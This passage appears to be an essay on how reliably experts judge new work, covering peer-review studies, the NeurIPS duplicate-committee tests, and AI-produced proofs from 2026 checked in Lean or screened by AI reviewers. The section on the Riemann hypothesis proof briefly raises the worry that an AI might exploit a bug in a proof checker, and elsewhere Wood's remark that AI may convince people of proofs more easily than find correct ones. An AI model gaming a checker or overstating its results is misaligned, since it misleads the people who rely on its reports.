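In one of these puzzles, White could advance a pawn to a4. The grandmaster considered this but rejected it because Black could reply by moving a rook to c5 and try to keep a material advantage. AlphaZero's main line contains the same reply, but White then pushes the pawn twice more to break up Black's pawns, and the rook turns out to be badly placed on c5. The grandmaster had given too much weight to the material.

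## How often do experts reject good work?

Even after studying AlphaZero's solutions, the grandmasters got 27 of 51 new puzzles wrong. The researchers could calculate this error rate because they counted both right and wrong answers. Nobody kept a similar count of experts' judgments on proofs like Heegner's or theories like Wegener's.

### What collections of rejected discoveries can show

In 1961 the sociologist Bernard Barber published a survey of discoveries that scientists had resisted, including Mendel's. Decades later Juan Miguel Campanario collected accounts by Nobel laureates whose prizewinning work was first rejected by journals or met with hostility from colleagues. According to *Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022), *Nature* rejected Enrico Fermi's paper on the weak interaction, one of the fundamental forces, for being "too removed from reality".

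Such collections show that experts sometimes reject extremely important work, and comparing the cases can suggest why. They cannot show how often this happens, because they leave out the good papers that experts accepted and the bad ones they rejected.

Suppose a field produces 10,000 papers, of which 100 are outstanding, and referees reject 20 of the outstanding papers and 6,000 of the others. An outstanding paper then has a 20 per cent chance of rejection, but only one in 301 rejected papers is outstanding. If the referees rejected only 600 of the other papers, they would be rejecting outstanding papers at a higher rate than the rest, but if they rejected all 9,900, they would be sorting papers very well. Someone collecting examples of rejected outstanding papers would find the same 20 in each case.

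### What happened to rejected papers

To do better, researchers need a journal's records of every submission. The sociologist Kyle Siler and his colleagues Lee and Bero obtained records of 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals in 2003 and 2004. According to *Peer review could reject breakthrough manuscripts, study shows* (2014), a news report on their work, the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) and *The Lancet* rejected 946 of them. Other journals later published 757 of the rejected manuscripts, so Siler's team could compare their citation counts.

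On the whole, the three journals chose well. Manuscripts that referees scored lower went on to receive fewer citations, and those that editors rejected without review received fewer than those they sent to referees. But the journals rejected the 14 most cited papers, 12 of them without review.

Missing all of the top 14 papers is less damning than it sounds, because the journals accepted so few. They had rejected about 92 per cent of the manuscripts that eventually appeared somewhere, so a lottery would have missed all 14 with a probability of about 0.92¹⁴, or roughly one in three. Editors had also rejected about three quarters of all the manuscripts without review, and a lottery would have put ten or eleven of the 14 among them. The figures therefore do not show a bias against outstanding work, though they do suggest that the journals were poor at spotting it. If a top paper had been three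 times as likely as an average one to get in, the chance of missing all 14 would have been only about 3 per cent.

Other studies also found that rejected papers are, on average, less successful. *The Validity of Peer Review in a General Medicine Journal* (Jackson, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2011) followed 507 submissions to the *Journal of General Internal Medicine*. On a scale where 1 is average, the papers the journal published had a citation score of 1.6, and those that appeared elsewhere scored 1.1. Part of this gap may be because people are more likely to read and cite a paper in a journal they follow.

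*The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* avoided this problem by comparing each rejected paper with others in the journal that eventually published it. On average, the rejected papers received only 40.3 per cent as many citations as the median paper in those journals. The experts who rejected them had apparently noticed a real difference.

Bornmann and Daniel (2010), in *The Usefulness of Peer Review for Selecting Manuscripts for Publication*, used later citations to judge a leading chemistry journal's decisions, and found that about 78 per cent of its acceptances were right. They warn that readers can't interpret such a figure without the base rate, which here is the share of submissions that were suitable for publication. If 75 per cent were suitable, a lottery would have done almost as well as the referees, but if only 20 per cent were, the referees did an excellent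 job.

### What citations leave out

All these researchers judged papers by their citations, which show how much other authors used a paper but not whether they believed it. In 1998 *The Lancet* published Andrew Wakefield's paper linking a childhood vaccine to autism. The journal retracted it in 2010, but it would count as a good paper by this measure because other scientists have cited it many hundreds of times, mostly to reject it.

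Citations can also make a sensible rejection look like a mistake. An editor may turn down a sound paper because it would suit a specialist journal better, and the authors may improve it before submitting it there. Referees may have wrongly called some of Siler's 14 papers incorrect, but editors rejected 12 of them without review and had probably not judged whether they were correct. None of these studies can give a rate of false rejection, because none included an independent check of which papers were correct.

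The same problem affects research on papers that became popular late. Specialists call them sleeping beauties. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, looked for them among 22 million papers from more than a century. Let c(t) be the number of citations a paper receives t years after publication, and draw a straight line ℓ(t) from its first year to its best year. They add up, over the years between,

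(ℓ(t) − c(t)) / max(1, c(t)).

A paper whose citations rise steadily stays on the line and scores 0. A paper that receives no citations for ten years and then 20 in the next year scores 0 + 2 + 4 + … + 18 = 90. One physics paper from 1951 scored 1,722, because physicists rarely cited it until 1994 and cited it most in 2000.

Ke and colleagues found no natural boundary between ordinary papers and sleeping beauties, which earlier studies had treated as rare exceptions. Scores for delayed recognition vary continuously, with many papers recognized a little late and a few extremely late. This is good evidence that early citations don't reliably predict a paper's eventual influence.

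"Sleeping beauties", papers that are rarely cited for years and then cited often, are weak evidence that experts overlooked correct results. One of the top sleeping beauties in physics is the 1935 paper in which Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued that quantum mechanics is incomplete. Leading experts had noticed it, since Niels Bohr published a reply within months. Later experiments ruled out the kind of theory that Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen hoped for, and most physicists now reject the paper's main conclusion. Another sleeping beauty is a 1901 statistics paper by Karl Pearson, who was already influential. Its method needs a lot of arithmetic, so it presumably became popular when computers could do the work.

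### Do referees dislike new ideas?

Two research teams, both including Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School, tested the common suspicion that experts give original work lower scores, and reached opposite conclusions.

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. The team recruited 142 researchers, who each scored 15 proposals chosen at random from 150, for a total of 2,130 scores. The evaluators did not know who had written the proposals. The team measured each proposal's novelty by taking the standard medical keywords that describe it and calculating what share of the possible pairs had never appeared together in an earlier paper.

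Scores rose with novelty up to a point, but the most novel fifth of proposals scored markedly lower than the rest. This finding comes from only 689 of the scores, and the experimenters could not assign novelty at random. They controlled for the topic, the applicant's record and the length of the proposal, among other things, but concede that highly novel proposals may actually have been worse on average.

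Boudreau and colleagues could assign evaluators at random, so their result about expertise is firmer. Evaluators whose own research was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower, out of ten, than those whose research was furthest from it. The researchers think that close experts see more of a proposal's faults. Ranking the proposals by the closest experts' scores instead of the average of all evaluators' scores moved each one by about 32 places. In two random orderings of 150 proposals, a proposal's position would differ by 50 places on average. Nobody knows which proposals would have led to good research, so we cannot tell whether the closest experts were too harsh or the other evaluators too lenient.

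Teplitskiy and colleagues studied finished papers instead, using the review files of *Cell*, *Cell Reports* and 47 physics journals. They counted a paper as novel if its reference list combined journals that authors seldom cite together. The average acceptance rate was 32 per cent, and the rate for the most novel fifth of papers was 5.9 percentage points higher than for the least novel fifth.

This preference came mostly from editors. Referees as a whole were close to neutral, although those at the physics journals slightly favoured novel papers. Among papers that referees liked equally, editors accepted the most novel fifth 7 percentage points more often, and at *Cell* the difference was 18 points. The acceptance rate was also almost 20 points higher for the most conventional fifth than for the least conventional. A paper can be both novel and conventional if it combines mostly familiar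 sources with a few unusual ones.

The study traced rejected papers through their later publication, and it could not find 46 per cent of those that *Cell* had turned down. If very novel papers are more likely to vanish after a rejection, the remaining data understate the risk that novel work is rejected. However, a check on some of the manuscripts as originally submitted gave consistent results. The measure of novelty is also narrow, because it is based on a paper's references. Royen's proof of the Gaussian correlation inequality used standard tools on a well-known problem and might have counted as conventional. Pauling objected to what Shechtman claimed, which a list of references may not reflect.

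The two results may both be right. Teplitskiy's team cites a model by Gross and Bergstrom, which starts from the fact that experts are surprised only by ideas they thought unlikely. A finished paper contains results that can change their minds, while a proposal does not yet have any. Unbiased experts might therefore mark down surprising proposals but welcome surprising papers. If so, studies of grant competitions are weak evidence of how referees treat a completed proof or experiment.

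### Two committees, one paper

Agreement between experts is easier to measure than correctness. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice sent a tenth of its submissions to two committees that didn't know each other's verdicts. Cortes and Lawrence organized the first test in 2014 and revisit it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report on a larger test from 2021 in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023).

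| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two verdicts | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Expected disagreement if both drew lots | 37.5% | 35% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | About 50% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

Many of the papers that split the committees of 2021 had no right answer. When the organizers asked the people in charge of these papers what had happened, they called the paper borderline in 48 per cent of their replies, stood by their own committee's decision in 45 per cent, and preferred the other committee's in 7 per cent. If every paper had either deserved a place or not, each split verdict would mean that one committee was wrong. The committees would then have misjudged 11.5 per cent of the papers on average, or more if both sometimes made the same mistake.

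A few of the committees' disagreements did involve a matter of fact, such as an incorrect proof or a flawed method that only one committee had found. The organizers eventually rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because each had a flaw they considered fatal.

Cortes and Lawrence tried to measure how much of a score is personal opinion. After correcting for harsh and generous reviewers, they attributed half of the variation to qualities of the paper on which reviewers agree, and half to the individual reviewer. They note that this implies a correlation of about 0.50, close to the 0.55 they observed between the two committees. But 0.50 is the correlation between two single reviewers. The committees' scores were averages over at least three, which should cancel out much of the personal opinion and raise the correlation to about 0.75. The observed correlation may be lower because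 reviewers discussed the papers within their committee and adopted each other's views, so that three of them provided less information than three who judged alone.

Cortes and Lawrence also looked at how often the papers had been cited seven years later. Among accepted papers, reviewers' scores had almost no relation to citations, with a correlation of 0.05. Among rejected papers that had appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to have more citations. They conclude that the committees were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. The difference between the two groups may be partly a statistical artefact, because nearly all accepted papers had high scores, and a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation. Cortes and Lawrence add that agreement between committees would not prove them right, since two committees that ranked papers by the number of references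 would agree perfectly.

### The same methods, or the same proof

In 1977 the psychologist Michael Mahoney tested referees with manuscripts he had written. All described the same experimental methods, but their results differed. Referees rated the methods more highly when the results suited their own theoretical views. Works in Progress' *The genius of the amateur* presents this tendency as one way academic science excludes outsiders.

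A surprising result makes a hidden mistake more likely, so a referee has reason to look harder for one. But Mahoney's referees were rating the methods as the manuscript described them, and an unwelcome result cannot make those methods worse. They made the same error as Nägeli and Pauling on a smaller scale, but Mahoney could compare them with referees who had seen the opposite result.

Mathematicians can also disagree about whether work is correct, even though a proof has no data that could turn out either way. In 2013 Matthew Inglis and his colleagues showed 109 research mathematicians a short argument from undergraduate calculus and asked whether it was a valid proof. They were far from unanimous, and applied mathematicians accepted it more often than pure mathematicians did. Most of those who accepted it did not change their minds after reading an objection that other mathematicians had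 raised.

These participants seem to have disagreed about how much a proof may leave unsaid. They had not overlooked anything difficult. Referees disagree about the same thing when a long proof has a gap. A journal may therefore reject a terse paper because it happened to choose a strict referee, even though another referee would have accepted it.

### Mistakes that referees miss

The opposite error, accepting bad work, is easier to study because experimenters can plant mistakes and count how many referees find. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on predatory publishers, describes the largest such test. Researchers put nine major and five minor errors into each of three medical papers that a journal had already accepted, then sent them to more than 600 of the BMJ's reviewers. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper. On average, they found about three or fewer of the nine major errors.

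Several referees catch more errors than one. If each has a one in three chance of noticing any given error, independently of the others, all three will miss it (2/3)³ of the time, or about 30 per cent, so they would miss two or three of the nine errors. Real referees would miss more, because they tend to miss the same errors, the ones that are harder to see.

But a referee can reject a paper without finding every mistake. For one of the papers in this trial, 76 per cent of reviewers without special training recommended rejection, compared with 84 or 92 per cent of those who had received short training, depending on the kind. Trained reviewers also found about one more major error, but this advantage had disappeared six months later. Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, examined ten studies of such training and concluded that it may slightly help reviewers detect errors.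 The trial used only faulty papers, so it cannot show whether trained reviewers would also reject sound papers more often.

In mathematics, published mistakes can go unnoticed for decades. *Proof errors*, by the cryptographer Bernstein, has a list of them that runs to October 2026. In 1961 Jan-Erik Roos published a theorem in abstract algebra that many people used, and Amnon Neeman found a counterexample only in 2002. A security proof from 2004 supported an encryption scheme that became an international standard. In 2018 two cryptographers found an error in the proof and showed how to attack the scheme in practice. The company Axiom Math recently announced counterexamples to more than 30 published claims about the classification of finite simple groups.

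This list has the same weakness as Campanario's collection, since nobody lists the proofs that were correct. One entry does include an error rate. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport went through 51 reviews of published papers that the mathematician George Bergman had written for *Mathematical Reviews*. In exactly a third of the papers, Bergman had found a false statement that the author believed. Lamport counted any such statement, so many of the mistakes may have been easy to repair.

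Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, describes a larger count from October 2026 in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). He and his colleagues asked the AI model GPT-6.1 Sol to extract the main theorems from papers on arXiv, where mathematicians post work before peer review, and look for counterexamples. They then had each counterexample verified and graded.

| Most serious problem found | January 2025 – July 2026 (656 papers) | August – September 2026 (137 papers) |
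|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Wording fails in an extreme case, but the intention is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| A central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

In the earlier period, 36 per cent of the papers contained an error that needed at least a simple repair. That is close to Bergman's figure of one third, though the two counts used different definitions and the papers in Bergman's count had been refereed.

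The fall in major errors from 5.9 to 1.5 per cent is probably real, but the later figure amounts to only two papers. Gehrunger thinks many authors now run an AI check before posting and correct the errors it finds. He also mentions that the model may be missing more errors, because more of the recent papers are partly the work of AI and a model may find errors in AI-written arguments harder to spot.

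A search for counterexamples finds only false theorems, not flawed proofs of true ones. It would have passed Kempe's flawed 1879 proof of the four colour theorem, because the theorem is true. The share of papers with a serious mistake in the proof must therefore be higher than the share with a false main theorem. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by using a checker based on GPT-5 to look for mistakes anywhere in published AI papers.

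### Why a stricter standard costs correct papers

A journal that wants fewer mistakes can tell its referees to be stricter. *Demanding peer review is associated with higher impact in published science* (2026) used the review files that *Nature Communications* makes public and found that papers with more demanding reviews later had more impact. But the journal publishes these files only for papers it accepts, so the study could not measure how often demanding referees kept out good papers.

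A simple model shows what happens to those papers. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers, of which 300 are correct, and a referee scores each one. Correct papers score 60 on average and wrong ones 45, but referees' impressions are unreliable, so the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The journal accepts every paper that scores above some pass mark.

| Rule | Correct papers rejected | Wrong papers accepted | Share of accepted papers that are correct |
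|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark 45 | 20 of 300 | 350 of 700 | 44% |
| Pass mark 52.5 | 68 of 300 | 159 of 700 | 59% |
| Pass mark 60 | 150 of 300 | 47 of 700 | 76% |
| Pass mark 52.5, average of two independent referees | 43 of 300 | 101 of 700 | 72% |

Raising the pass mark from 45 to 60 makes the journal much more reliable for its readers, but the journal then rejects half of all correct papers. Changing the pass mark can't reduce both errors (accepting wrong papers and rejecting correct ones) at once, because some wrong papers look better than some correct ones. A second independent referee reduces both, because two impressions contain more information than one. A numerical test of a key step or a formal proof reduces both far more effectively.

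Stricter selection at NeurIPS 2021 would have brought decisions closer to chance. If the conference had accepted only the papers that a committee picked for special presentation, one committee would have chosen 29 and the other 25, with three in common. Beygelzimer and colleagues calculate that this is 8 per cent better than drawing lots, compared with 35 per cent better at the actual acceptance rate. *Peer review effectiveness* (2016), from the European Association of Science Editors, makes a similar point about the medical journals Siler studied, where methods that raise the average quality of published papers may also raise the risk of rejecting outstanding ones.

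Authors can send a rejected paper to another journal, as most of those in Siler's study did. In the model with a single referee and a pass mark of 52.5, a correct paper has a 77 per cent chance of acceptance at each journal. If the journals judge independently, nearly 99 per cent of correct papers will be accepted within three attempts. But so will 54 per cent of wrong papers, because each new submission is another chance for a referee to miss the mistake.

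## How well have experts judged results produced by AI?

A referee's impression matters less when anyone can test the result directly. A few results that AI systems produced in 2026 take minutes to test. Others took specialists a weekend to read, and one proof is so long that people have checked it only by computer.

### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, rules that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. For example, the map

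(x, y) → (x + y², y)

sends (1, 3) to (10, 3). The polynomial map (u, v) → (u − v², v) reverses it and sends (10, 3) back to (1, 3).

The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much it stretches a tiny region around each point. If the map sends (x, y) to (p, q), the determinant is

(∂p/∂x)(∂q/∂y) − (∂p/∂y)(∂q/∂x).

For the map above, the determinant is 1 · 1 − 2y · 0 = 1 at every point. If a polynomial map has a polynomial reverse, the determinants of the two maps multiply to 1. Two polynomials can multiply to 1 only if both are constants, so the map's determinant must be constant. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured the converse, that every polynomial map with a nonzero constant determinant has a polynomial reverse.

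In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, who later released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, posted a counterexample that an AI model had found. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, reports that the map's determinant is −2 at every point, but that it sends three points to the same place. The map has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send that one place back to all three points.

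To check this, one can differentiate the polynomials, multiply out the determinant and confirm that every term containing a variable cancels, leaving −2. Then one can put the three points into the map and compare the results. Anyone who distrusts the algebra can instead calculate the determinant at random points. If it were a polynomial of degree 30 that was not always −2, and each coordinate were picked at random from the whole numbers up to a million, the chance of getting −2 would be at most 30 in a million. The chance that three such tests would all miss the error is less than one in 30 trillion.

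Alpöge posted the result on a Sunday, and by the time Kevin Buzzard woke up in London the next morning, someone had checked it in Lean. Several mathematicians had published incorrect proofs of the conjecture over the years, and other experts had to find the mistakes. Readers can check a counterexample without that work, because they do not need to know how anyone found it. Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, accepted the result but told Roytburg that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story" about it. Paul Erdős had made the same complaint about the Monty Hall simulation.

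A short proof is nearly as easy to judge. In the spring Liam Price, an amateur, gave GPT-5.4 Pro an Erdős problem that had been open for sixty years, and the model produced a correct proof of less than a page. According to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026), the Stanford mathematician Jared Lichtman compared it to the perfect proofs that Erdős imagined God keeping in a book. Price was as much an outsider as Thomas Royen, who waited more than a year for experts to read his proof, but experts read Price's sooner.

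### The unit distance conjecture

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved a conjecture that most experts believed. Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. His best arrangement was a square grid. For example, 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², so in a grid with spacing 1, moving 1 across and 8 up, or 7 across and 4 down, leads to a point √65 away. There are 16 such moves, so shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 gives every point far enough from the edge 16 neighbours at distance 1.

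Let m be the squared distance before shrinking. Multiplying m by another prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 doubles the number of neighbours. But the grid has to grow too, because it needs at least roughly m points to use the distance √m.

| m | Neighbours at distance √m | Neighbours as a power of m |
|---|---|---|
| 65 = 5 · 13 | 16 | m^0.66 |
| 1,105 = 65 · 17 | 32 | m^0.49 |
| 32,045 = 1,105 · 29 | 64 | m^0.40 |
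| 1,185,665 = 32,045 · 37 | 128 | m^0.35 |

Erdős conjectured that for any fixed ε > 0, every large enough set of n points has fewer than n^(1+ε) pairs at distance 1. The model disproved this by showing that for some fixed ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs.

*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified version of the disproof. The points of a square grid correspond to numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1. Erdős kept this number system and enlarged the grid, whereas the model kept the region the same size and used larger and larger number systems. Each number in these systems has f complex values, much as a + b√2 has a partner a − b√2, so it marks a point in a space with f complex coordinates. The construction takes the numbers whose coordinates all stay within a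 fixed bound and plots only the first coordinate of each, which gives points in the plane. If a number u has absolute value 1 in every coordinate, then the points plotted for x and x + u are exactly 1 apart.

The resulting set has n points, where n is at most A^f, and each point has on average at least B^f neighbours at distance 1. A and B stay the same as f grows, so if B is greater than 1, the average number of neighbours is at least n raised to the fixed power log B / log A.

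This requires very many numbers u. Among the numbers a + bi, 101 = (10 + i)(10 − i), and dividing one factor by the other gives (99 + 20i)/101, which has absolute value 1. In the larger systems, 101 splits into f pairs of factors. There are k + 1 ways to divide an exponent k between the two factors of each pair, which makes (k + 1)^f combinations. But these factors are ideals, not numbers, and only combinations in the same class produce a u. The number of classes, called the class number, is the subject of Heegner's theorem, and here it is at most C^f for some fixed C. This leaves at least ((k + 1)/C)^f values of u, and k can be as large as necessary.

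The model's version always used k = 1 and many primes instead of only 101, so it had to make all of them split while keeping the class number under control. After reading it, Will Sawin noticed that one prime and a high power are enough. According to the essay *Who verifies the verifier?*, the experts read an argument of about a hundred pages. The complete proof by Alon and colleagues takes about four, partly because it cites a 1964 theorem by Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich that guarantees suitable number systems exist. The example in this shorter proof gives an ε of only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any positive value refutes the conjecture.

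### Who checked the disproof

Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked the proof inside OpenAI, according to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science. They then asked Daniel Litt, who knew the relevant number theory, and he soon convinced himself that it was correct. Sawin received OpenAI's email at the start of a weekend and spent all of it on the problem. Gizmodo's *An OpenAI Model ‘Disproved’ a Famous Math Conjecture* reports that by Monday he had decided to write his own paper with an improved result.

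Nine mathematicians signed the companion paper, but they did not all check the proof in detail. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, wrote that he lacked the background in algebraic number theory to do so. He would still have recommended the AI's paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* if a human had written it.

The experts accepted the disproof within days, although nearly all of them had expected the conjecture to be true. Gowers had thought a little about the problem but never considered that the conjecture might be false. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample and had thought of using number systems of increasing degree, but found this "a very scary dynamic" that often leads nowhere. He suggests AI systems may have an advantage because they can explore such constructions for longer without being overwhelmed.

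The short proof made the experts' work much easier. Victor Wang, another of the nine, wrote that if even the simplified argument had been a bit longer, "participants may have been less willing to invest time in checking details". OpenAI had contacted these specialists about one of the best-known problems in combinatorics, so a longer proof of a less famous theorem might well go unread.

Melanie Matchett Wood, also one of the nine, pointed out that the success does not show how often AI systems have claimed proofs that were wrong. She expects that AI will often find it easier to convince people it has a proof than to find a correct one. Experts also had a recent reason to be cautious about OpenAI. In October 2025 the company said that its model had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the model had found solutions that were already in the literature (Korbonits, 2026, *The Verification Problem*).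 Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, publicly and correctly objected to the claim. Seven months later he signed the companion paper.

As of late May, nobody had formalized the disproof. Anyone who formalizes it in Lean must either prove the Golod–Shafarevich theorem as well or assume it. A version that assumes the theorem would not be a complete formal proof, but it would check the new part of the argument, which experts had most reason to doubt.

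### Answers that the graders already knew

The First Proof project gave experts an easier task, grading AI answers to questions they had already solved. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own research. They kept their proofs encrypted for about a week so no model could find the answers online.

OpenAI posted attempts at all ten and initially thought that six were probably correct. After the organizers and other mathematicians commented, it accepted that one of the six was wrong. It had made this mistake even with experts giving its models feedback during the week, although the rules did not allow human mathematical help.

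For the stricter second round, the organizers prepared new problems between March and June and decided to test and grade four systems themselves, so a company's opinion of its own answers no longer affected the result. The systems were ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three university systems that called publicly available models. But graders of such a test still have an advantage over referees, because they can compare the AI's answer with a known proof if they get lost.

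### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The mathematicians who read the unit distance proof had one result to consider, but in October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts at once. About 45 per cent of them included some Lean code. The company later withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, and according to Xena, none of the three had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that the code protects against mistakes, because more than half of the manuscripts had none and all three withdrawals were due to the same error.

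Most or perhaps all of the papers were also hard to read, even for experts, according to a complaint passed on by theHigherGeometer (2026), who posts about mathematics on Mastodon. The commentator asked why OpenAI had not produced better versions, since Claude had written a clearer version of the paper on the unique games conjecture, a central question in computer science, when a colleague asked it to.

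A mathematician might throw away one of these papers because they cannot follow it, even if they have worked on the problem for years. This would not be a false rejection, because they have not judged the result to be wrong. A journal could fairly return such a paper to its author, particularly if the author could easily have made it readable. Bruno Schoeneberg was in much the same position as this mathematician when he reviewed Heegner's paper.

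Readers who discard a correct paper make a mistake if they then say that its proof fails, as later critics of Heegner did. Discarding it can also amount to neglect if everyone who could judge it does the same. Such neglect is less likely now than in 1952, because a reader can ask an AI system to explain an obscure step. But the explanation may be wrong or may change the argument in ways that are easy to miss, so the reader still has to check it against the original proof.

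### DeMillo and Lipton's objection

Lean could check papers when there are too many for people to read. Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made the classic objection to this kind of checking in their 1979 essay *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, which criticized attempts to prove computer programs correct. They argued that mathematicians usually trust a theorem without having seen every logical step, because colleagues have read the proof, explained it in lectures, found simpler versions and used the theorem in other work, so a mistake would probably have come to light. They thought formal proofs were too long and dull for anyone to do this, and so could not earn the same trust.

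The objection applies well to some of OpenAI's Lean code. In November, theHigherGeometer (2026) named another paper whose code apparently does not state the main theorem. The paper is about the homotopy hypothesis, the idea about ∞-groupoids behind Voevodsky's false theorem. Someone preparing a lecture on the code would notice the missing theorem, which a program that checks the code would not detect.

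The best reply is that a proof assistant takes over only one of the jobs readers do, which is finding invalid steps. Mathematicians believed Kempe's proof for eleven years, which suggests that proof assistants do this job far more reliably than people. People still have to judge the formal statement, but they can read it and argue about it, as DeMillo and Lipton recommend. If many people use the same definitions, as they do in the library Mathlib, a wrong definition is also likely to cause problems that somebody notices.

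This reply works only if the definitions get that attention. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are Lean specialists who support formalizing mathematics on a large scale, but in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* they warn that doing it badly would at best waste resources and would more likely cause lasting damage.

The reply also doesn't address one part of the objection, which is that simplifying and reusing a proof helps people understand it as well as exposing mistakes. David Bessis, a former mathematician quoted by Physics World, complains that a proof in Lean may be unreadable and so teach mathematicians little. That is a good reason to want a better proof, but it doesn't cast doubt on the theorem.

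### The Riemann hypothesis

Experts accepted the November 2026 proof of Riemann's 1859 hypothesis in about a day, because they could test its seventeen million lines of Lean without reading them. They had good reason to ignore it, since people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and almost all of these proofs are wrong, as Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

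*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how volunteers answered four questions that Buzzard had set out eight days before the release.

| Question | What the volunteers did |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement the right one? | Used the statement already in Mathlib, which experts had vetted |
| Does the code compile? | Compiled it on dozens of machines and obtained the same exported proof |
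| Does it prove that statement? | Put Mathlib's statement in a separate file and used two programs to compare it with the theorem |
| Is the proof valid? | Ran Lean's own kernel and several other checkers on the exported proof |

The statement, which takes only a line or two, is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. Mathematicians normally leave out the exception for 1, because the zeta function has no value there. But functions in Lean need a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one at 1, and the exception stops that arbitrary choice from affecting the hypothesis.

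The checkers worked on an exported list of proof steps rather than the original code, so a malicious program hidden in that code could not have interfered with them. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem if ordinary set theory is consistent.

In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls finishing con-leche just before the volunteers needed it. After that year's bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers, some people worried that an AI asked to prove a hard theorem might exploit a bug instead of proving it. Breitner had not seen any AI do this unless somebody had asked it to. By December, developers could compare 36 checkers on a public website.

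It would be hard to replace these checks with human reading. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. At 100 pages a day, one person would need nearly seven years to read them. Lean is not the main reason for the length. The ratio of a formal proof's length to that of the ordinary proof is called the de Bruijn factor (Computational Complexity, 2026). This proof has at most 68 lines of Lean for each written page, not much more than a page of print contains. The Flyspeck project needed about 2,000 lines for each page of Hales's original text, although many of those lines replaced his computer programs.

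On the same day, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo that also claimed to prove the hypothesis. Within hours, readers who used AI models to examine it reported problems. Both proofs were far too long to check by hand in a day. The important difference was that a computer could check the other proof completely, while readers of Masullo's draft could only look for mistakes.

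The speed of AI progress surprised experts more than the result itself. In July Buzzard told Roytburg that AI could not yet produce a delicate 150-page proof, because language models tended to fill gaps with plausible nonsense. He may have been right at the time, but the forecast his remark implied would have been out of date within four months.

### Machine reviewers

Most papers have no complete formal proof, so some researchers use AI systems to decide which ones are worth an expert's time. These systems can make the same errors as human referees, and a strict one may reject correct work.

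Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, built a system called OSVERIFY with this risk in mind. It divides a proof into smaller and smaller parts and uses a model to list possible errors in each. The model then checks each one separately to see whether the error is real and whether it ruins the proof. OSVERIFY rejects a proof only if at least one error passes both tests. The researchers limit the share of correct proofs it may reject and try to make it reject as many wrong ones as possible.

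Let p be the share of proofs that are correct, f the share of correct proofs that the system rejects and s the share of wrong proofs that it rejects. For every correct proof that gets through, experts then have to read on average

1 + (1 − p)(1 − s) / (p(1 − f))

proofs. Suppose that 5 per cent of proofs are correct and that the system may reject 5 per cent of those. The table uses the rates that Nie and colleagues measured on solutions to First Proof problems, with a fairly weak model, gpt-oss-120b.

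| Method | Wrong proofs rejected | Proofs read per correct proof |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0% | 20 |
| Ask the model for 16 verdicts on the whole proof | 35.9% | 13.8 |
| OSVERIFY | 58.0% | 9.4 |
| OSVERIFY with extra training | 62.3% | 8.5 |

The filter saves experts about half of their reading, but the reported results are optimistic because Nie and colleagues chose the pass mark after seeing which correct solutions each mark would have rejected. Users with new proofs could not do that. The savings also depend heavily on how many correct solutions the filter is allowed to reject. On problems from the Putnam competition, the untrained system rejected 70.4 per cent of the wrong solutions when it was allowed to reject 5 per cent of the correct ones, but none when it had to keep every correct solution.

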